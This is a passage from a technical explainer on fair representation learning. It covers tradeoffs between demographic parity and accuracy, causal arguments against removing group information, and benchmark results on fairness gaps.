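Even a code that met all three demands would face a more basic problem, because group membership may be correlated with what the classifier is supposed to predict. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that under exact demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their outcome rates.

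To prove the bound, suppose 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 would repay a loan, and the lender accepts the same share r of each. In group 1, the lender must be wrong about at least |0.6 − r| of applicants, because the share accepted differs from the share who would repay by that much. In group 0, it must be wrong about at least |r − 0.4|. These add up to at least 0.2 for any r, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.1 or more. The bound does not depend on the sizes of the groups. If all the errors are in the smaller group, overall accuracy may hardly fall.

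Parity has this drawback even when a classifier uses the raw data, so it isn't specific to the FFVAE. But when a code contains no group information, everyone who uses the code has to accept the drawback.

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) use a causal argument to reach the broader conclusion that removing group information can't be both effective and harmless unless the training and test data differ. Removal is *effective* if it takes out group information that an ordinary model would have used, and *harmless* if it loses nothing that helps with prediction on the test data. They divide the features of, say, a skin image into those caused by the disease and those caused by group membership, such as pigmentation. They assume that an ordinary model doesn't use information that doesn't help it predict. Removal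 can then be effective only if, in the training data, pigmentation helps to predict the label beyond what the disease features already provide. If the test data come from the same distribution, pigmentation helps there too, so removing it isn't harmless.

Jones and colleagues supported this with 660 training runs on medical images. When training and test data matched, removing group information with an adversarial method left accuracy about the same or lowered it.

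Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, measured how much removing group information worsens results on other fairness criteria. They tested fair normalizing flows rather than the FFVAE because that method came closer than the alternatives to removing group information. They also deleted half of the positive cases from the group that had fewer, which exaggerated the difference between the groups. The table gives some of their results before and after removal. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. *Equalized odds* extends equal opportunity by requiring groups to have equal acceptance rates among negative cases as well as positive ones.

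| Data | AUROC | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.85 → 0.67 | 0.43 → 0.05 | 0.20 → 0.28 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 → 0.71 | 0.30 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.71 → 0.64 | 0.21 → 0.02 | 0.15 → 0.11 |
| Chest X-rays (edema) | 0.84 → 0.83 | 0.15 → 0.01 | 0.10 → 0.05 |

On Communities and Crime, one of Creager's datasets, removal nearly achieved parity, but the model lost about half of its advantage over guessing and the equalized-odds gap widened. Across all seven tasks, that gap grew on four and shrank on three. On the X-rays, removal barely reduced accuracy.

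Parikh and colleagues prefer to make codes match across groups only among people with the same outcome. On the Dutch data, this kept the AUROC at 0.89 and reduced the equalized-odds gap to 0.03, but the parity gap stayed at 0.27. The impossibility result of Matsui Smola and Smola extends to codes. When outcome rates differ between groups, a code that matches both overall and among people with the same outcome is useless for prediction.

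### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

All of these losses are measured against the recorded outcomes, and parity may be the right aim when those outcomes are biased. Suppose the recorded rates are again 0.6 and 0.4, but the true rate is 0.5 in both groups, because the records wrongly count 10% of group 1 as successes and 10% of group 0 as failures. A classifier that is right about everybody satisfies parity. Measured against the records, it has an error rate of 0.1 in each group, for a total of 0.2, which equals Zhao and Gordon's bound. The apparent loss of accuracy comes entirely from mistakes in the records. Matching codes within each recorded outcome, as Parikh and colleagues recommend, would build those mistakes into the representation.

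This is a good reason to want parity, but parity doesn't constrain which members of a group the classifier accepts, so removing group information may not recover the true labels. Jones and colleagues also trained models on data in which they had corrupted one group's labels, then tested them on correct labels. Removing group information gave little benefit. It helped mainly when the bias lay in how one group's images looked and group membership was easy to recognize from the images.

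Someone must also decide whether the records are biased, because the data alone can't show this. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, warn that a remedy suited to one causal model may be wrong for another that fits the data equally well. A difference in disease rates could reflect physiology, unequal access to care or careless labeling. In their view, an expert has to judge which causal paths are unfair. The FFVAE lets a user postpone that judgment until the task is known, but doesn't help the user make it.

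*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers firmer assurances to users who have settled on parity. The user sets a maximum parity gap and a confidence level. The method trains an adversary to guess the sensitive attribute from a candidate code, then uses separate data to estimate the worst gap that any later classifier could produce. If it cannot establish at the chosen confidence level that this gap is within the user's limit, it returns no code. The guarantee assumes an optimal adversary, which training can only approximate.
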